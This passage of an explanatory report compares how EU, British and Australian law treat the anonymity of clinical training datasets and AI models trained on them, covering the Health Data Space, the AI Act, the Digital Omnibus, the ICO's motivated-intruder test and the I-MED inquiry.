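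The developer must work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which it can't copy patients' records. It must not re-identify anyone or try to. This ban applies directly to the recipient of the data, which fills a gap in HIPAA. The fine for breaking the ban, or for taking personal data out of the environment, can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Hospitals and developers can still agree to share data outside this system under the GDPR.

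### Whether model weights may leave

The regulation has no separate rule for model weights, the parameters that a developer would want to take away after training. Under its general rule, users may download only non-personal data, and the access body must review each download. A developer can therefore probably download the weights only if the model is anonymous under the EDPB's test.

Checking this will be difficult. A reviewer can notice that one row in a table of averages describes a single patient, but can't inspect the 16 gigabytes of weights in a typical 8-billion-parameter model that way. The access body would have to rely on the developer's documentation or test the model by attacking it. It would also have to assume that outsiders might eventually obtain the weights, since it can't recall them after release.

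The case for release would be strongest for a model trained with differential privacy for each patient, and weak for one fine-tuned for several epochs on real replies. A developer could instead take out a grading rubric, which a reviewer can read line by line. The regulation has no obvious equivalent of PhysioNet's compromise for models that may contain patient data.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act leaves the GDPR in force and mainly adds duties to document and test AI systems. It does not determine whether a dataset or a model is anonymous. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. A hospital that fine-tunes such a model on a modest number of conversations would not normally become the provider of a new model.

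Under the EU AI Act, a medical assistant counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. Its provider must then record where the training data came from and why it was originally collected, and check the data for errors and bias. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these duties, until August 2028 at the latest for medical devices. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the Commission's changes to the Act on May 7, 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

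### The Digital Omnibus

A second part of the same package, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The Commission wanted the definition of personal data to state that information is not personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. This resembles the SRB ruling, but the EDPB and the EDPS, which regulates EU institutions, objected that it went beyond the court's case law and would significantly narrow the definition (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

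The definition of personal data has not changed, and it now seems unlikely to. The member states agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A Council working paper describes a new Article 29a, which would move part of the test for identifiability from the GDPR's preamble into its binding text. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes a new definition, Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and the final negotiations can begin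 only after that.

The member states' position would make it easier to train AI on personal data under legitimate interest. In *AI*, the campaign group noyb argues that companies could then use almost any personal data without consent, and that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. The effect on clinical dialogue depends more on Article 9. The Commission's proposal included an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. A dataset of medical conversations contains health data by design, so it would be a poor fit for that exception.

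### The British motivated intruder

Britain kept the GDPR's test when it left the EU. In guidance from March 2025, its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the test by imagining a "motivated intruder" who starts with no knowledge of the people in a dataset but wants to identify one of them. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more, but is not assumed to have specialist hacking skills or to commit burglary.

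Ruth's message would probably fail, because the intruder could go to the island and ask for the farrier. A hospital could imitate the intruder by giving a web-searching model a sample of its transcripts, with a contract and technical controls to stop the model's operator from keeping the data.

The basic test is less suited to a neighbour or relative, who already knows a good deal about the patient. The ICO tells organisations to consider such people too, which matters for clinical conversations because they contain so many family details.

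In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without permission from the organisation responsible for de-identifying it. The Act provides defences, including one for researchers who test the de-identification and promptly report what they find.

### The Australian inquiry into I-MED

Australia's Privacy Act stops applying to information once nobody is reasonably identifiable from it. In an inquiry that ended in August 2025, the country's privacy regulator examined a transfer of medical training data from the radiology company I-MED to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai. Between 2020 and 2022, I-MED had provided patient scans from fewer than 30 million imaging sessions, along with the radiologists' reports.

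I-MED had used software to find and remove text, blacked out the borders of images where identifying text often appears, replaced patients' identifying numbers with scrambled codes and changed dates. Its contract also banned re-identification. A few identifiers got through by mistake, and the companies dealt with them when they found them. The privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, was satisfied that the data had been de-identified well enough to fall outside the act and took no further action.

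The case shows that a few failures in a very large dataset do not necessarily make the whole transfer unlawful in Australia, and that contracts can count in a company's favour. It is a weak precedent for clinical dialogue because it concerned mostly images. Software can black out the border of an X-ray without harming the picture, but Ruth's trade is harder to remove because it is in the middle of a sentence about her symptoms. The case was also only a preliminary inquiry, so it produced no binding ruling, and it did not decide whether a trained model can contain personal information.

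### How the regimes compare

| Regime | The dataset | The model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Outside HIPAA once it meets Safe Harbor or Expert Determination, though state laws and contracts may still apply | No settled test under HIPAA; national security rules can restrict licensing a model known to reproduce bulk health data |
| European Union, GDPR | Personal for a hospital with the key, and for anyone else with means reasonably likely to identify a patient | Anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about any patient in the training data is insignificant |
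| European Health Data Space, mostly from 2029 | Available with a permit in a secure environment, with re-identification banned | May probably leave the environment only if anonymous |
| Britain | Personal if a motivated intruder, or someone with relevant prior knowledge, could probably identify a patient | The same test probably applies, but without detailed criteria like the EDPB's |
| Australia | Outside the Privacy Act if nobody is reasonably identifiable | Not decided in the I-MED inquiry |
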